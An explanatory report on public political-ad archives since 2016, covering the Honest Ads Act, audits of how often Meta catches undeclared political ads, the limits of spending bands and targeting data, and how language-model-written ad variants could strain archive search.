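# Public political-ad archives and AI-generated microtargeted messages

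## Why the archives were built after 2016

An ad archive is a public, searchable collection of ads that a platform or public body keeps. Facebook, Google and Twitter each opened one for American political ads between May and August 2018, under names such as "ad library" and "transparency center". A record typically holds a copy of the ad, the name of whoever paid for it, and rough information on its cost and audience. Reporters and researchers can use an archive to find ads they were never shown. The companies built the archives after a series of disclosures about the 2016 presidential campaign, in which a foreign organization and a domestic candidate had both used online ads' ability to reach millions of people without anyone else knowing the ads exist.

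### Buying and showing an online ad

Most advertisers on Facebook buy ads without speaking to a salesperson. Schrage (2017), then the company's head of policy, wrote in *Hard Questions* that the vast majority of its more than five million advertisers used self-service tools. They set up a Page (a public profile for a business, cause or person), attached a credit card and paid to promote their posts. Advertisers can choose their audience by age, place or interests, upload a contact list such as email addresses, or ask the platform to find people who resemble their existing supporters. Microtargeting means using personal data of this kind to show different messages to small groups.

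The advertiser chooses who may see an ad, and an automatic auction then determines which of those people see it. According to The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram*, a trade article on Facebook's parent company, the system runs an auction whenever a user opens the app, billions of times a day. The highest bid does not always win, because the system also considers how likely the user is to engage with the ad and a measure of the ad's quality. Google's *About the Display Network ad auction* describes a similar ranking based on bids, campaign goals and a quality score.

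The Hill's *Facebook says Trump paid more than Clinton for digital advertising* cites a former Facebook product manager on how predicted engagement affects bids. He said that if the model predicts an ad is ten times more likely to engage a user than a competitor's, the advertiser's effective bid is ten times higher. A one-dollar bid for the more engaging ad would then beat a nine-dollar bid for the other. Andrew Bosworth, a Facebook executive, did not dispute the logic but denied that it had given Donald Trump cheaper ads in 2016. Vanian (2018) reported in *Facebook Says Donald Trump Paid More for Online Ads Than Hillary Clinton* that Bosworth said Trump's campaign had paid slightly more per thousand impressions than Clinton's on most days. An impression is one showing of an ad, so a person who sees the same ad three times adds three impressions but counts once toward the ad's reach.

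Whatever its effect on prices in that election, this kind of auction gives advertisers a reason to look for the wording that each group responds to. An easy way to find it is to run many wordings at once and keep the ones that work. Each combination of text, image and headline is a version of the message, and all of one sponsor's versions of the same message make up a family.

A television spot, by contrast, goes out to everyone watching the channel, including reporters, fact-checkers and the opposing campaign. Federal rules also required stations to publish who runs a political ad, when it runs and how much it costs (The Washington Times, 2017). The *Honest Ads Act* (U.S. Congress, 2023), a later text of a bill first introduced in 2017, argues that this exposure discourages candidates from making false or contradictory statements to different people. A microtargeted ad appears only in the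 feeds of people who match the advertiser's targeting and whom the ad auction selects, and it disappears when the advertiser stops paying. The bill's argument is about incentives, and it cites no cases of candidates contradicting themselves, but before 2018 outsiders had no systematic way to look for such cases.

### What came out after the campaign

On September 6, 2017, Facebook's chief security officer disclosed that some 470 fake accounts and Pages, probably run from Russia, had spent about $100,000 on roughly 3,000 ads between June 2015 and May 2017 (Stamos 2017). Most of the ads did not mention the election, voting or a candidate. They addressed race, immigration, gun rights and LGBT issues, from positions across the political spectrum. A broader search that included ads with even weak signs of a Russian origin found about $50,000 more in spending, on about 2,200 ads.

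The Internet Research Agency, a Russian organization whose staff posed as American activists online, bought the ads through the 470 accounts. In the following weeks, Schrage said that about 10 million people in the United States had seen at least one of the ads, and that 44 percent of the impressions came before election day. He also said that a quarter of the ads reached no one because they won no auctions, that half cost less than three dollars each, and that 99 percent cost less than a thousand. No Facebook employee had dealt with the buyers in person, and the company had not known when it sold the ads that they might be part of a Russian operation. Some of the buyers had paid in Russian currency, but Facebook considered this a poor warning sign on its own, since most people who pay that way do nothing wrong.

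These were small sums for a presidential campaign, and more than half the impressions came after the vote, so the figures are poor evidence of whether the ads changed any votes. They are better evidence of how little anyone could see of this advertising. Facebook at first gave the ads only to Congress and the special counsel, citing legal limits on releasing account information. House Intelligence Committee Democrats later published all 3,519 ads in *Exposing Russia's Effort to Sow Discord Online*, partly because Congress lacked the technical expertise to analyze them and hoped that researchers and news organizations would. By then the estimate of people exposed had risen to 11.4 million. The same release put the audience for the agency's unpaid posts at more than 126 million, about eleven times as many, and an archive of ads would not have included those posts.

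Other disclosures concerned the Trump campaign, which was openly the buyer of its ads. *Trump campaign's embrace of Facebook shows company's growing reach in elections* (Anchorage Daily News, 2017) reported in October that the campaign had run 175,000 variations of its ads on the day of the final debate alone, out of view of the broader public. The Next Web (2018) reported in April that the campaign had run 5.9 million ad variations, against about 66,000 ads for Clinton over the same period, a ratio of roughly ninety to one. Trump's campaign tested variations quickly, dropped the weak ones and put more money behind those that worked, while Clinton's team aimed for wide appeal.

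The number comes from a Bloomberg story published that month about a white paper that, according to BuzzFeed News, had circulated inside Facebook just after the election, so it is the company's own count. It counts variations of ads. Gary Coby, the Republican National Committee's director of advertising, described the differences between them as small, such as adding subtitles or using a video in place of a still image. The total therefore does not show how many distinct messages the campaign sent or which voters received them.

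### The Honest Ads Act

Six weeks after Stamos's disclosure, on October 19, 2017, the Democratic senators Amy Klobuchar and Mark Warner and the Republican John McCain introduced a bill to extend the broadcast rules to the internet. Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Klobuchar, McCain Introduce Legislation to Improve National Security* (2017) sets out its core. Any digital platform with at least 50 million monthly viewers would have had to keep a public file on every buyer who spent more than $500 in total on political ads there. The file would have contained:

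- a digital copy of the ad
- a description of the audience that the ad targeted
- the number of views
- the dates and times of publication
- the rates charged
- the buyer's contact information

Platforms would also have had to make reasonable efforts to keep foreign nationals from buying such ads.

*Section by Section*, a summary of the bill from Senator Mark Warner's office, adds that the file had to be online and machine-readable and that platforms had to keep each record for at least four years. If an ad referred to a legislative issue instead of a candidate, the record had to name the issue. This mattered because most of the Russian ads had named no candidate.

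The file would have shown the audience an advertiser aimed at, the part of microtargeting that outsiders find hardest to reconstruct. It would have been less reliable at identifying the buyer. The $500 threshold applied to a person or group, and the file was to name the "true purchaser", so both depended on the platform knowing who was behind an account. Facebook had sold ads to 470 accounts without realizing that they were connected.

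The Honest Ads Act never became law. According to LegiScan's tracking page, the bill had 31 Democratic sponsors, one Republican and one independent, was referred to the Senate Rules Committee, and received one subcommittee hearing, in June 2018, before the Congress ended. Its provisions later passed the House as part of a larger election bill, which stalled in the Senate.

The act that senators reintroduced in 2023 would let a platform treat several versions as a single ad if they contain no material differences, for instance if they differ only in the recipient's name or in size, color, font or layout (U.S. Congress, 2023). Much of that rule makes sense for variations of the kind Coby described, since separate records for each font are unnecessary. But it does not directly settle whether two ads that make the same argument in entirely different words count as one.

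### The archives of 2018

The companies acted before Congress did. Within a week of the bill's introduction, Twitter promised a transparency center and thanked the sponsors by name. Facebook also announced its plans that October, and on launch day its staff told reporters that the company was not waiting for legislation.

Facebook's archive opened on May 24, 2018. According to Leathern's (2018) *Shining a Light on Ads With Political Content*, anyone who wanted to run political ads in the United States had to verify their identity and location. Each ad had to carry a "paid for by" label, and a copy stayed in the archive for up to seven years. The rules covered issues as well as elections. Facebook started with a list of 20 issues, including health and civil rights, and drew on the Comparative Agendas Project, an academic effort that catalogs what governments work on. If Facebook caught a political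 ad that the advertiser hadn't declared, it would take the ad down and archive it anyway, though it admitted at launch that it would miss some.

For each ad, the archive gave a spending range, an impressions range, and the age, gender and location of the people who had seen it, but not the audience the advertiser had chosen. In Facebook's *Q&A on Transparency for Electoral and Issue Ads* (2018), a transcript of the launch-day press call, a reporter asked for that information. Rob Leathern, the product director in charge, replied that the people who actually saw an ad were a better guide to its impact than the advertiser's intent. That is a fair point about impact, but an ad is microtargeted because of the audience the advertiser chooses, and Facebook promised less information about that choice than the Honest Ads Act would have required. Leathern also acknowledged that advertisers "test lots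 of different versions" and said that Facebook was considering other ways to present the data.

The archive began with ads from early May 2018. It did not include the Russian ads or any ads from the 2016 campaigns, so readers cannot use it to check the figure of 5.9 million versions. At first, readers needed a Facebook account to use the archive, which Digiday noted as a difference from Twitter's tool. By October 2018, according to Facebook's *Introducing the Ad Archive Report* (2018), anyone could search the archive, and the company had added a report on the largest spenders.

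Twitter opened its Ads Transparency Center on June 28, 2018, months later than it had first promised. Visitors could search for any account and see the ads it had run in the past week. For US federal campaign ads, the center also showed billing information, spending, impressions and demographic targeting, according to Engadget's *Twitter's Ad Transparency Center shows you who pays for ads* (2018). VentureBeat reported that those records would stay searchable indefinitely.

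Google followed on August 15. Its archive covered only federal election ads, and Smith (2018) wrote in *Introducing a new transparency report for political ads* that the company was still exploring how to include issue ads and state and local races. Google's archive was the easiest of the three to analyze in bulk, since anyone could download the whole dataset or run their own queries on it. Google updated the data every week and broke spending down by state and congressional district.

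Researchers almost immediately used the new data to make calculations that nobody outside Facebook could have made in 2016. In July 2018 a team at New York University used Facebook's data to show that Trump was the largest political advertiser on the platform. *The Biggest Spender of Political Ads on Facebook?* (Frenkel, 2018) reported that at least 37 million people had seen ads from him and his political action committee since May.

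A company can limit or withdraw what it offers voluntarily. Twitter announced in October 2019 that it would ban all political ads, and Fortune (2020) reported that Facebook and Google had considered bans, at least for the last days or weeks before an election. Facebook chose to keep ads in its archive for seven years so that the archive would cover a full six-year Senate term. It has kept to that limit. According to an update to Leathern's launch post, the oldest ads would start to leave the archive on May 24, 2025.

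### What a language model adds

In 2016 a campaign could produce a great many versions of an ad without writing much. Software could combine twenty texts, twenty images and ten headlines into 4,000 versions. But because the wordings repeat, someone who finds one of the twenty texts in an archive can search for a sentence from it and find the other 199 ads that use it. Writers' time limited the number of wordings.

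A language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to write new text on request, removes most of that limit. A campaign against a fuel tax can ask for one message to farmers about the price of diesel, another to night-shift nurses about the drive home, another to retired couples about visiting their grandchildren, and then a thousand more, at almost no cost per message. All of them serve the same sponsor and purpose, but no two need share a sentence, so a keyword search that would have found every version in 2018 now finds only one.

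Anyone who relies on an archive needs to know whether it can detect that ads recorded as unrelated are machine-written versions from one campaign, and whether it can identify who paid for them. Success at one does not guarantee success at the other. The Trump campaign's millions of versions had a known sponsor but still escaped public view, while Facebook sold the Russian ads one by one for almost two years without recognizing their common buyer. Both tasks also require the ads to be in the archive, which depends on how a platform decides which ads are political.

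## Which ads enter an archive and which are missed

An ad enters a political ad archive only if someone identifies it as political. Meta requires advertisers on Facebook and Instagram to declare political ads when they buy them, and it reviews ads to find any that were not declared. Nearly all the political ads in Meta's archive are there because the advertiser declared them. Sponsors who want to stay hidden have no reason to declare their ads, so those ads are archived only if Meta's review finds them. Emails, text messages and chatbot conversations go through neither step, so the archive misses them.

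### The path of an ad on Meta

To declare an ad political, an advertiser first needs authorization, an identity and location check that Facebook introduced in 2018. An authorized advertiser can then create the "paid for by" text, or funding statement, which names the person, page or organization that pays. *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues, 2022) reports that Facebook at the time enforced these rules for elections and social issues in about 60 countries, and for elections alone in about 60 more. Declaring ads was voluntary everywhere else.

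Next, the advertiser declares the ad political while setting it up and attaches the funding statement. A declared ad goes into the archive when it runs, and Facebook did not appear to check afterwards whether it belonged there.

Meta also reviews ads before they launch, mostly with automated systems and sometimes with people. If the review finds political content in an undeclared ad, Meta rejects the ad, so it never runs or enters the archive, and outsiders cannot learn that anyone tried to run it. Facebook said that in the months before the 2020 US election it had rejected about 3.3 million ad submissions aimed at the United States from advertisers who had not completed authorization. The number of distinct ads may be lower, because an advertiser can submit the same ad again.

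Some undeclared ads pass this review and start running. Automated systems or user reports can still flag them, and Meta then takes them down and adds them to the archive with a notice that they ran without a disclaimer (Meta's *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics*). The archive shows which page ran the ad but not who paid for it, because the advertiser never supplied a funding statement.

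If Meta misses a political ad altogether, how long the public can see it depends on the country. In most places, non-political ads are visible only while they are active, so a missed political ad disappears when the campaign ends. European Union law requires the largest platforms to keep a repository of all ads, political or not, and Meta keeps EU ads there for a year after their last impression. A missed ad can still be found there among millions of commercial ones, but without the political label and the spending figures that come with it.

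Research that relies on Meta's political label has the same gaps as the label. Kubinec and Mahajan (2025), in *Fifty Shades of Greenwashing*, looked for misleading climate messages in 11 million ads that Meta had classified as political, so their data could not have included an oil company's undeclared ad that Meta never caught.

### What counts as political

Meta's broad definition covers any ad that is made by, on behalf of or about a candidate, political figure or party, is about an election, referendum or social issue, or is regulated by law as political advertising. Facebook's guidance adds that a social issue ad must seek to influence public opinion, which leaves a lot to judgment. For example, a health charity's ad for free vaccinations may or may not seek to influence public opinion.

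Google's *Political content* policy is narrower. In the United States, it defines an election ad as one that features a current officeholder or candidate, a political party, or a measure that has qualified for a state or territory ballot. The definition does not include social issues. Google's 2018 archive was limited to federal races, but the definition in its *Update to Political Content policy (July 2024)* (2024) also lists state and territory offices.

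Meta and Google could classify ads from the campaign against a fuel tax described earlier differently. An ad that tells farmers the tax will raise the price of diesel is political on Meta if it seeks to influence opinion on an economic issue. On Google, the same ad is political only if it features a politician, a party or a qualified ballot measure. If one sponsor paid for a thousand versions written by a language model, Google's archive would include those that name the governor and leave out those that mention only fuel prices.

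In some countries, such as India and Israel, Google treats every ad from a party's or candidate's verified account as an election ad, whatever its wording. This kind of rule works only for advertisers who have said who they are.

Meta exempts publishers it has identified as news organizations, so they can pay to promote a story about a candidate without declaring the ad. Google ended a similar exemption, along with one for products and services, worldwide on February 15, 2022 (Search Engine Land's *Google Ads updated political content policies*).

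### The audit of 2020 and 2021

Le Pochat and colleagues ran the most thorough test of Facebook's review. Facebook's archive website listed every ad that a page was currently running, political or not, and the team copied those lists about once a day from July 9, 2020 to February 9, 2021. They checked each ad again 14 days after first seeing it to find out whether Facebook had since labeled it. The data covered 4.2 million political ads and 29.6 million others from 215,030 pages, each of which had run at least one ad that Facebook's archive counted as political.

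Facebook flagged 72,678 undeclared ads as political within those 14 days. Three of the researchers compared a random sample of 300 of these ads from the United States with Facebook's own definition of a political ad, and judged that 55 percent were not political. One of the mislabeled ads was from a Las Vegas car dealer and promoted new models and competitive prices (Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Samples of ads misclassified by Facebook*).

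To find the ads that Facebook missed, the researchers identified pages that plainly belonged to politicians, parties and campaign committees. Facebook's rules make every ad from these pages political, so the researchers did not need to judge the ads' content. They counted the ads that the page had not declared and Facebook had not caught.

| Undeclared ads | Caught by Facebook | Missed by Facebook |
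|---|---|---|
| Political | 32,487 | 116,963 |
| Not political | 40,191 | (does not apply) |

Facebook's precision, the share of ads it flagged that really were undeclared political ads, was 0.45 (32,487 of 72,678). Its recall, the share of undeclared political ads that it flagged, was 0.22 (32,487 of 149,450). According to Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Summary of findings*, Facebook misjudged 83 percent of the ads in the table.

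Both measures overstate Facebook's performance. The researchers could not agree on whether 23 percent of the sampled ads that Facebook caught were political, and the precision calculation counts all of those as correct. Only 22 percent of the sample was clearly political. The recall calculation includes catches from every kind of advertiser but counts misses only on obviously political pages, so it omits political ads that Facebook missed from charities, advocacy groups and businesses. On the obviously political pages, Facebook caught 6,010 of 122,973 undeclared ads, or 4.9 percent. The study also tracked only pages with at least one political ad on record, so it could not measure misses on pages with no declared or detected political ads.

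The audit found that Facebook missed 0.85 percent of ads from political pages in the United States and up to 45 percent in Malaysia, the worst country. These are shares of all the ads the pages ran, including those they had declared, and the American figure is low mainly because American political advertisers usually declare. When they didn't, Facebook caught 416 of 11,356 ads, or 3.7 percent. An American archive is therefore close to complete for known political actors who follow the rules, but much less informative about others.

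Facebook was fairly quick to catch the ads it did detect, 40 percent of them within a day. But those ads had already collected more than two billion impressions before it caught them. It labeled about 49,000 other ads only after they had stopped running, which put them in the archive but was too late to protect viewers.

Being caught had little effect on the advertisers. The 75 pages with the most caught ads all kept advertising, and only 22 declared a larger share of their ads afterwards, most of them briefly. Facebook paused all political ads in the United States after the November 2020 election. During the pause, 1,018 pages that had previously declared all their political ads ran 71,426 undeclared ones.

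### Audits from 2024 to 2026

These figures are nearly six years old, and Meta has since changed its rules and systems, but more recent audits have not found that it catches a much larger share. In *No Embargo In Sight*, Bouchaud, Faddoul and Çetin used the EU's all-ads repository, which includes ads that have ended. They trained a language model on more than 3,000 hand-labeled ads and ran it on 30 million ads from January and February 2024 in 16 EU countries. They estimated that advertisers had left 66 percent of political ads undeclared, that Meta had caught fewer than 5 percent of those, and that 60 percent of its catches were wrong. Meta caught 22.8 percent of undeclared political ads in Ireland and 3.9 percent in Hungary. A related paper, Bouchaud and Liénard's (2024) *Beyond the Guidelines*, estimated that Meta caught 7.7 percent overall.

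These estimates depend on how accurately the model classifies ads. About 98 percent of the 30 million ads were commercial, according to CNRS News' *Russian propaganda floods Europe’s social networks*, so mistaking even a small share of them for political ads would inflate the number of misses. A simpler check also suggests that Meta misses most undeclared political ads. Meta had caught 16.3 percent of 293 such ads in France that named President Emmanuel Macron. Some of the ads the study uncovered belonged to pro-Russian campaigns.

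Ads can fall under the rules without having a political purpose. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Facebook failed to block thousands of political ads peddling false information* (2024) reported on more than 10,000 unlabeled ads that featured 20 European politicians. Most of the ads were for investment scams. Meta had removed 94 percent of the ads in the United Kingdom but only 20 percent of those in Spain. One account was still active after Meta had taken down 38 of its 537 ads.

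Google stopped selling political ads in the EU in September 2025, and Meta did the same in October, citing the legal uncertainty of a new EU regulation (Meta's *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025)). Meta now accepts no political ads there except voting information from election authorities. Advertisers can no longer declare any others, so those that still run are labeled political only if Meta catches them.

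Hungary, which held a parliamentary election in April 2026, has been the main test of the bans. Most political ads disappeared, according to Political Capital (2026), a Budapest research institute that collected much of the data. Some kept running, and Meta's enforcement against them varied widely between campaigns. Lakmusz's *Despite Meta’s ban, Fidesz candidates successfully posted 162 political ads on Facebook* (2026) reported in February that 14 candidates of the governing party had advertised without interruption in January, and SEE Check's *The Consequences of Meta’s Political Ad Ban* gives the full count. Three other reports cover the remaining campaigns in the table: Liberties' *Hungary’s Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026), a civil liberties group's brief for the European Commission; Krekó and Molnár's *The Houdini Ads*; and Voltsichina, Molnár and colleagues'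 (2026) *The Enforcement Gap*.

| Campaign | Ads | Labeled political by Meta | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three lifestyle and news pages promoting the justice minister | 1,257 | 45 | 4% | Liberties |
| Fourteen governing-party candidates, January 2026 | 181 | 19 | 10% | SEE Check |
| AI-generated videos from a pro-government group | 94 | 89 | 95% | Krekó and Molnár |
| "Dog Adventures," a page with unknown operators | 121 | 121 | 100% | Voltsichina and colleagues |

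The share of ads labeled also depends on the day someone checks. Of a set of 456 ads from governing-party pages, Meta had labeled 31 percent by February 13, 2026, and 71 percent three days later. The archive shows an ad's current label but not when Meta added it, so it doesn't show how long the ad ran unlabeled. Meta had labeled nearly all of the 94 AI-generated ads by mid-February, but the group had already spent at least 56 million forints, about €148,000.

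Liberties attributes much of the unevenness to Meta judging ads by their content rather than by who runs them. The English version of Meta's policy covers any ad by a candidate, but the Hungarian version can be read as covering only ads that try to influence an election's outcome. In practice, Meta often let candidates run ads about local events or government programs.

The "Dog Adventures" page shows that a campaign can continue even when every ad is labeled. It promoted five AI-generated videos to a single constituency of about 76,000 registered voters. In 111 of 116 cases, when one ad ended, another with the same video appeared by the next day. Meta labeled all 121 ads and removed some, but Voltsichina and colleagues saw no sign that it acted against the page itself. The ban failed to stop the campaign, but the archive worked fairly well. It holds all 121 ads, which the researchers used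 to trace the pattern, though not the name of whoever paid for them.

Google removed none of the 15 ads that Political Capital reported to it, although they were substantially identical to material Meta had already removed. According to Liberties, Google also deletes ads from its public archive when it takes them down, so researchers who did not save a copy while an ad was running can no longer examine it.

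A stricter review would also have drawbacks. When its ban began, Meta rejected every ad from Faktograf, a Croatian fact-checking outlet. Faktograf was later able to advertise again, but could not promote its articles about Donald Trump.

### A thousand versions

Suppose a sponsor runs 1,000 undeclared versions of one message from a single page, and all of them have passed the review before launch. If Facebook catches each version with probability 0.22, the recall from the 2022 audit, it will catch 220 on average and the other 780 will keep running.

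The chance that Facebook catches none of the 1,000 versions is 0.78 to the power of 1,000, which is effectively zero. Even at the 4.9 percent rate for political pages, which would leave about 951 versions running, it would almost certainly catch at least one. The archive record for that ad would name the page but not the payer, though Meta can see which account paid. Anyone who then looked at the rest of the page could find the other 999 versions.

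If a catch triggers a review of the whole page, far fewer versions keep running. If the sponsor launches the versions one after another, the first catch comes on average at the fourth or fifth, and reviewers can stop almost all the rest before they run. If all 1,000 launch at once, the versions that the automated system missed run until reviewers find them. If reviewers recognize nine in ten of those, 78 keep running instead of 780.

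Le Pochat and colleagues recommended something close to this, with stricter monitoring of political pages and firmer consequences for repeat offenders. But most catches are wrong. More than half of the 13,900 pages with a caught ad had never declared a political ad, and many were probably ordinary businesses. Reviewing every page after one catch would waste a lot of effort, and removing every ad on such pages would do real harm. Waiting for ten catches would spare most of those businesses and still expose the campaign in the example, which produces about 220 catches at the higher rate and 49 at the lower. However, a page review covers only one page. In Hungary, a page created overnight continued a campaign that Meta had just removed, and Meta did not visibly connect the two.

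These calculations all assume that the 1,000 decisions are independent. But versions of one message share a topic, a sponsor and often an image, and the same software checks them all. If it fails to recognize one version as political, it may miss the rest for the same reason. In the extreme case, Facebook has a 22 percent chance of catching all 1,000 and a 78 percent chance of catching none. The average number still running is 780, as before, but the chance of at least one catch falls from near certainty to 22 percent. In the other 78 percent of cases, there is no catch to trigger a page review.

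The Hungarian figures suggest that real campaigns fall between these extremes. Meta labeled 4 percent of one campaign's ads and all of another's, which is implausible if it caught each ad independently with the same probability, so its decisions do cluster by campaign. Part of the difference may be because researchers and journalists drew Meta's attention to only some campaigns. Decisions can also differ within a campaign. Krekó and Molnár describe a video that ran in 30 nearly identical versions, of which Meta had at one point labeled only 21.

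Dependence between detection decisions could also help the archive, if Meta applied each detection to every copy of the same ad. Bouchaud and colleagues found that it does not do so systematically, even though exact copies are easier to match than reworded ones. *Facebook Ads Monitor* (2020), a study of Brazil's 2018 election, compared the text of 835 undeclared political ads with Facebook's archive and found matches for only 34, where the advertiser had declared one version of an ad but not another. This kind of comparison finds no matches when a language model has reworded every version. Rewording might also make the detection decisions more independent, which would give the software more chances to detect at least one version. None of these audits isolated machine-reworded versions, so how much that would help is unknown.

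## What a record says about sponsor, spending, reach and targeting

Anyone can open an archived political ad's record on Meta's website, and developers can write software to retrieve it through an API. For an American ad, the record does not show whom the advertiser targeted. Meta began publishing that information in 2022, but the public sees only totals for each advertiser's page, and only approved researchers can see the targeting of individual ads. Google shows everyone the targeting of each election ad, which is easier because Google allows very little targeting.

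### One record on Meta

Meta's developer documentation page *Archived Ad* lists 20 fields that apply to a political ad in the United States. Seven of them, including the funding statement, spending and impressions, do not exist for ordinary American ads. The table shows how the main fields might look for an invented ad, the version of the fuel-tax message written for night-shift nurses.

| Field | Invented entry | Who supplies it |
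|---|---|---|
| Library ID | A long number | Meta |
| Page | Fair Roads Ohio | Advertiser |
| Text | "After a twelve-hour night, the drive home shouldn't cost more." | Advertiser |
| Start and stop times | October 5 to October 12 | Advertiser |
| Funding statement | Fair Roads Ohio Committee | Advertiser |
| Spending | Under $100 | Meta |
| Impressions | Under 1,000 | Meta |
| Estimated audience size | 10,000 to 50,000 | Meta |
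| Age and gender of viewers | 41% women aged 35–44, 30% women aged 45–54, 29% others | Meta |
| Region of viewers | 100% Ohio | Meta |

The number of records is a poor guide to the number of messages, because each Library ID belongs to an ad rather than a message. If an advertiser edits the text, the targeting or the spending limit, Meta stores the edited ad under a new ID, according to its *Table schema*. One message can therefore have several records with the same text. A single record can also hold several texts, because one ad may run in more than one version.

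The record lists the start and stop times the advertiser chose. If the stop time is blank, the ad runs until the advertiser ends it or the budget runs out. The record gives one spending figure for the whole run, so a reader can't tell whether the advertiser spent the money evenly or all on the last day.

The age, gender and region fields describe the people who saw the ad. The auction picks these people from the audience the advertiser selected, so the two groups can differ a lot. The ad in the table might have been targeted at women over 35, or at every adult in Ohio. Nothing in the record mentions nursing, so a reader would have to guess the audience from the ad's wording.

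*A Security Analysis of the Facebook Ad Library*, a 2020 audit of the archive's first year by Edelson, Lauinger and McCoy, describes a group of pages that sold "TrumpCare" health plans and a "Heroes Home Buyers Program". The records showed that the health plan ads went to people aged 65 and older. The researchers suspected from the text that the home loan ads were for veterans and police officers, but they could not check because Facebook did not publish audience data that detailed.

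The estimated audience size, roughly the number of accounts that match the advertiser's criteria, comes closest to a public measure of microtargeting. Meta's *Ad Library API* describes a filter on this field that lets a researcher list the political ads whose criteria matched no more than 1,000 accounts. The field shows the size of the audience but not the criteria that defined it. No field shows whether generative AI made the ad.

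### The arithmetic of ranges

Meta reports the spending on each ad in bands: under $100, $100–499, $500–999, $1,000–5,000 and so on, up to more than $1 million. It reports impressions in similar bands, starting at under 1,000.

These bands are adequate for a campaign with a few large ads. An ad that cost $40,000 appears as $10,000–50,000, so a reader knows the sponsor spent at least $10,000. But if the sponsor spends the same $40,000 on 1,000 versions at $40 each, every record shows a cost of under $100, and the records are consistent with any total from almost nothing to almost $100,000. If each version also had fewer than 1,000 impressions, the total number of impressions could be anywhere from 1,000, one for each version, to 999,000.

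Analysts often assume that each ad cost the middle of its band. Here that gives $50 per version and a total of $50,000, which is fairly close. But the assumption fails when most ads fall near the bottom of the lowest band, as many of the Russian ads of 2016 would have. Edelson and colleagues found 23 related pages, such as "Our Part Of Ohio" and "Union Patriots", that spent $163,539 in total and an average of $23 per ad, which implies about 7,100 ads. If all of them were in the lowest band, the midpoint method would give a total of about $355,000, more than twice the true figure.

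The researchers could give an exact total because Meta also publishes a daily summary, the Ad Library Report. It lists the exact spending for each combination of page and funding statement if that spending is above $100. If Fair Roads Ohio runs all 1,000 versions from one page under one statement, the summary shows $40,000.

The exact total also shows that at least 401 versions received some money, since each cost less than $100. The sponsor may have spent $40 on each of the 1,000 versions, or nearly $100 on each of 401 and nothing on the rest. The archive would reveal the winners of a test like the Trump campaign's in 2016 only if spending on them rose above $100 each.

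The summary gives no exact spending figure for small advertisers. In the audit, 71,462 combinations of page and statement, or 56.7 percent, spent less than $100 each. Together they ran 136,887 ads but spent at most $7.1 million, about 1 percent of all the political spending the researchers recorded. According to the audit, an advertiser with many pages, each below $100, would never appear with an exact figure.

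The bands also make it hard to work out the combined audience of a family of versions. Suppose one version has an audience that is 80 percent over 65, another has an audience that is 20 percent over 65, and both are listed at under 1,000 impressions. Combining the two percentages requires each version's impression count. If the first had 999 impressions and the second had one, almost 80 percent of the impressions went to people over 65. If the counts were reversed, the share would be about 20 percent, but the two records would look the same.

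### Targeting data since 2022

Facebook left advertisers' targeting choices out of its archive in 2018 but decided to publish them in 2022. Jeff King, a Meta vice president, said the new data meant "looking at an advertiser strategy for what they were trying to do" (Malay Mail, 2022).

The public part is a summary for each page. In Meta's example, the summary could show that a page had run 2,000 ads in the last 30 days and aimed 40 percent of its spending at people in Pennsylvania. According to *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (Sapiezynski, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024), the summaries cover age, gender, location, interests and other detailed criteria, and whether the advertiser used a custom audience (a list of particular people, such as a contact list) or a lookalike audience (people who resemble those on such a list). For each criterion, the summary gives the number of ads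 that used it and the share of the budget spent on those ads.

The summary does not connect the criteria to particular ads. Sapiezynski and colleagues describe an advertiser that ran two ads and targeted two interests, the broadcaster NPR and the reality show *Duck Dynasty*. The advertiser may have shown one ad to liberal listeners and the other to conservative viewers, or aimed both ads at both groups, and the summary looks much the same either way. The Honest Ads Act's warning about contradictory statements concerns the first case, in which each group sees a different ad. For the fuel-tax campaign, the summary could list nurses, farmers and retired couples, with a share of the spending for each. A reader could match the groups to the ads when the wording mentions diesel or night shifts, but not when the ads differ only in tone or emphasis.

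The names of the criteria can also mislead. In January 2022 Meta removed targeting options that refer to political affiliation, race and other sensitive topics. Sapiezynski and colleagues then studied 22,479 accounts that ran political ads in the month before that year's midterm elections. To learn whether advertisers were using harmless-looking interests as substitutes, they uploaded lists of registered Republicans and Democrats to Facebook's advertising tools and asked how many people in each group had a given interest. They measured the skew of an interest as

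skew = (share of Republicans − share of Democrats) / (share of Republicans + share of Democrats)

The scale runs from −1, when only Democrats have the interest, to 1, when only Republicans do. Facebook associated the musician Ted Nugent with 12.3 percent of the Republicans and 5.2 percent of the Democrats, a skew of about 0.4. In another calculation, which used lists of voters by race, the interest "The Breakfast Club (movie)" belonged mostly to Black users, probably because Facebook confuses the 1985 film with a radio show of the same name. Advertisers spent millions of dollars on ads that included or excluded people by interests with a strong partisan or racial skew. A summary that lists Ted Nugent is accurate, but readers need a measurement like this one to see that the interest may be a proxy for being Republican. The voter lists came from seven Southern states, so the racial skews in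 particular may differ elsewhere.

Meta did not include the targeting summaries in its official API, so the team collected them through an undocumented interface, which returned nothing for 4.9 percent of requests.

### What approved researchers can see

Meta keeps a separate dataset that shows how each ad was targeted. *Increasing Transparency Around US 2020 Elections Ads* (Schiff, 2021) announced a pilot for academic researchers. The pilot covered more than 1.65 million American ads from the three months before the 2020 election (Meta, 2021). Meta said it left out ads with fewer than 100 impressions to protect users' privacy. If an advertiser had run 1,000 versions of an ad and each had reached a few dozen people, that rule would have removed all of them. The full dataset, published in May 2022, includes ads with a single impression (Meta, *Updates and differences in the datasets*). It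 covers political ads since August 3, 2020, in every country where Meta offers its authorization and disclaimer tools.

Researchers can join this dataset to the archive records by ad ID and see each ad's wording next to the criteria the advertiser chose, such as age, gender, location, language, interests and job titles. This is the best available evidence of which message a sponsor meant for which group, and it would answer the question about NPR and *Duck Dynasty*, though it has gaps.

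The most important gap concerns custom audiences. The dataset shows, as true or false, whether an ad used a list uploaded by the advertiser, but not who was on the list or how the advertiser compiled it. If a campaign divides its voter file into nurses and farmers and uploads two lists, the entries for both ads read "true" and are otherwise identical. Larger political advertisers frequently use such lists, according to earlier research cited by Edelson and colleagues. The dataset is therefore least informative about campaigns that sort voters themselves.

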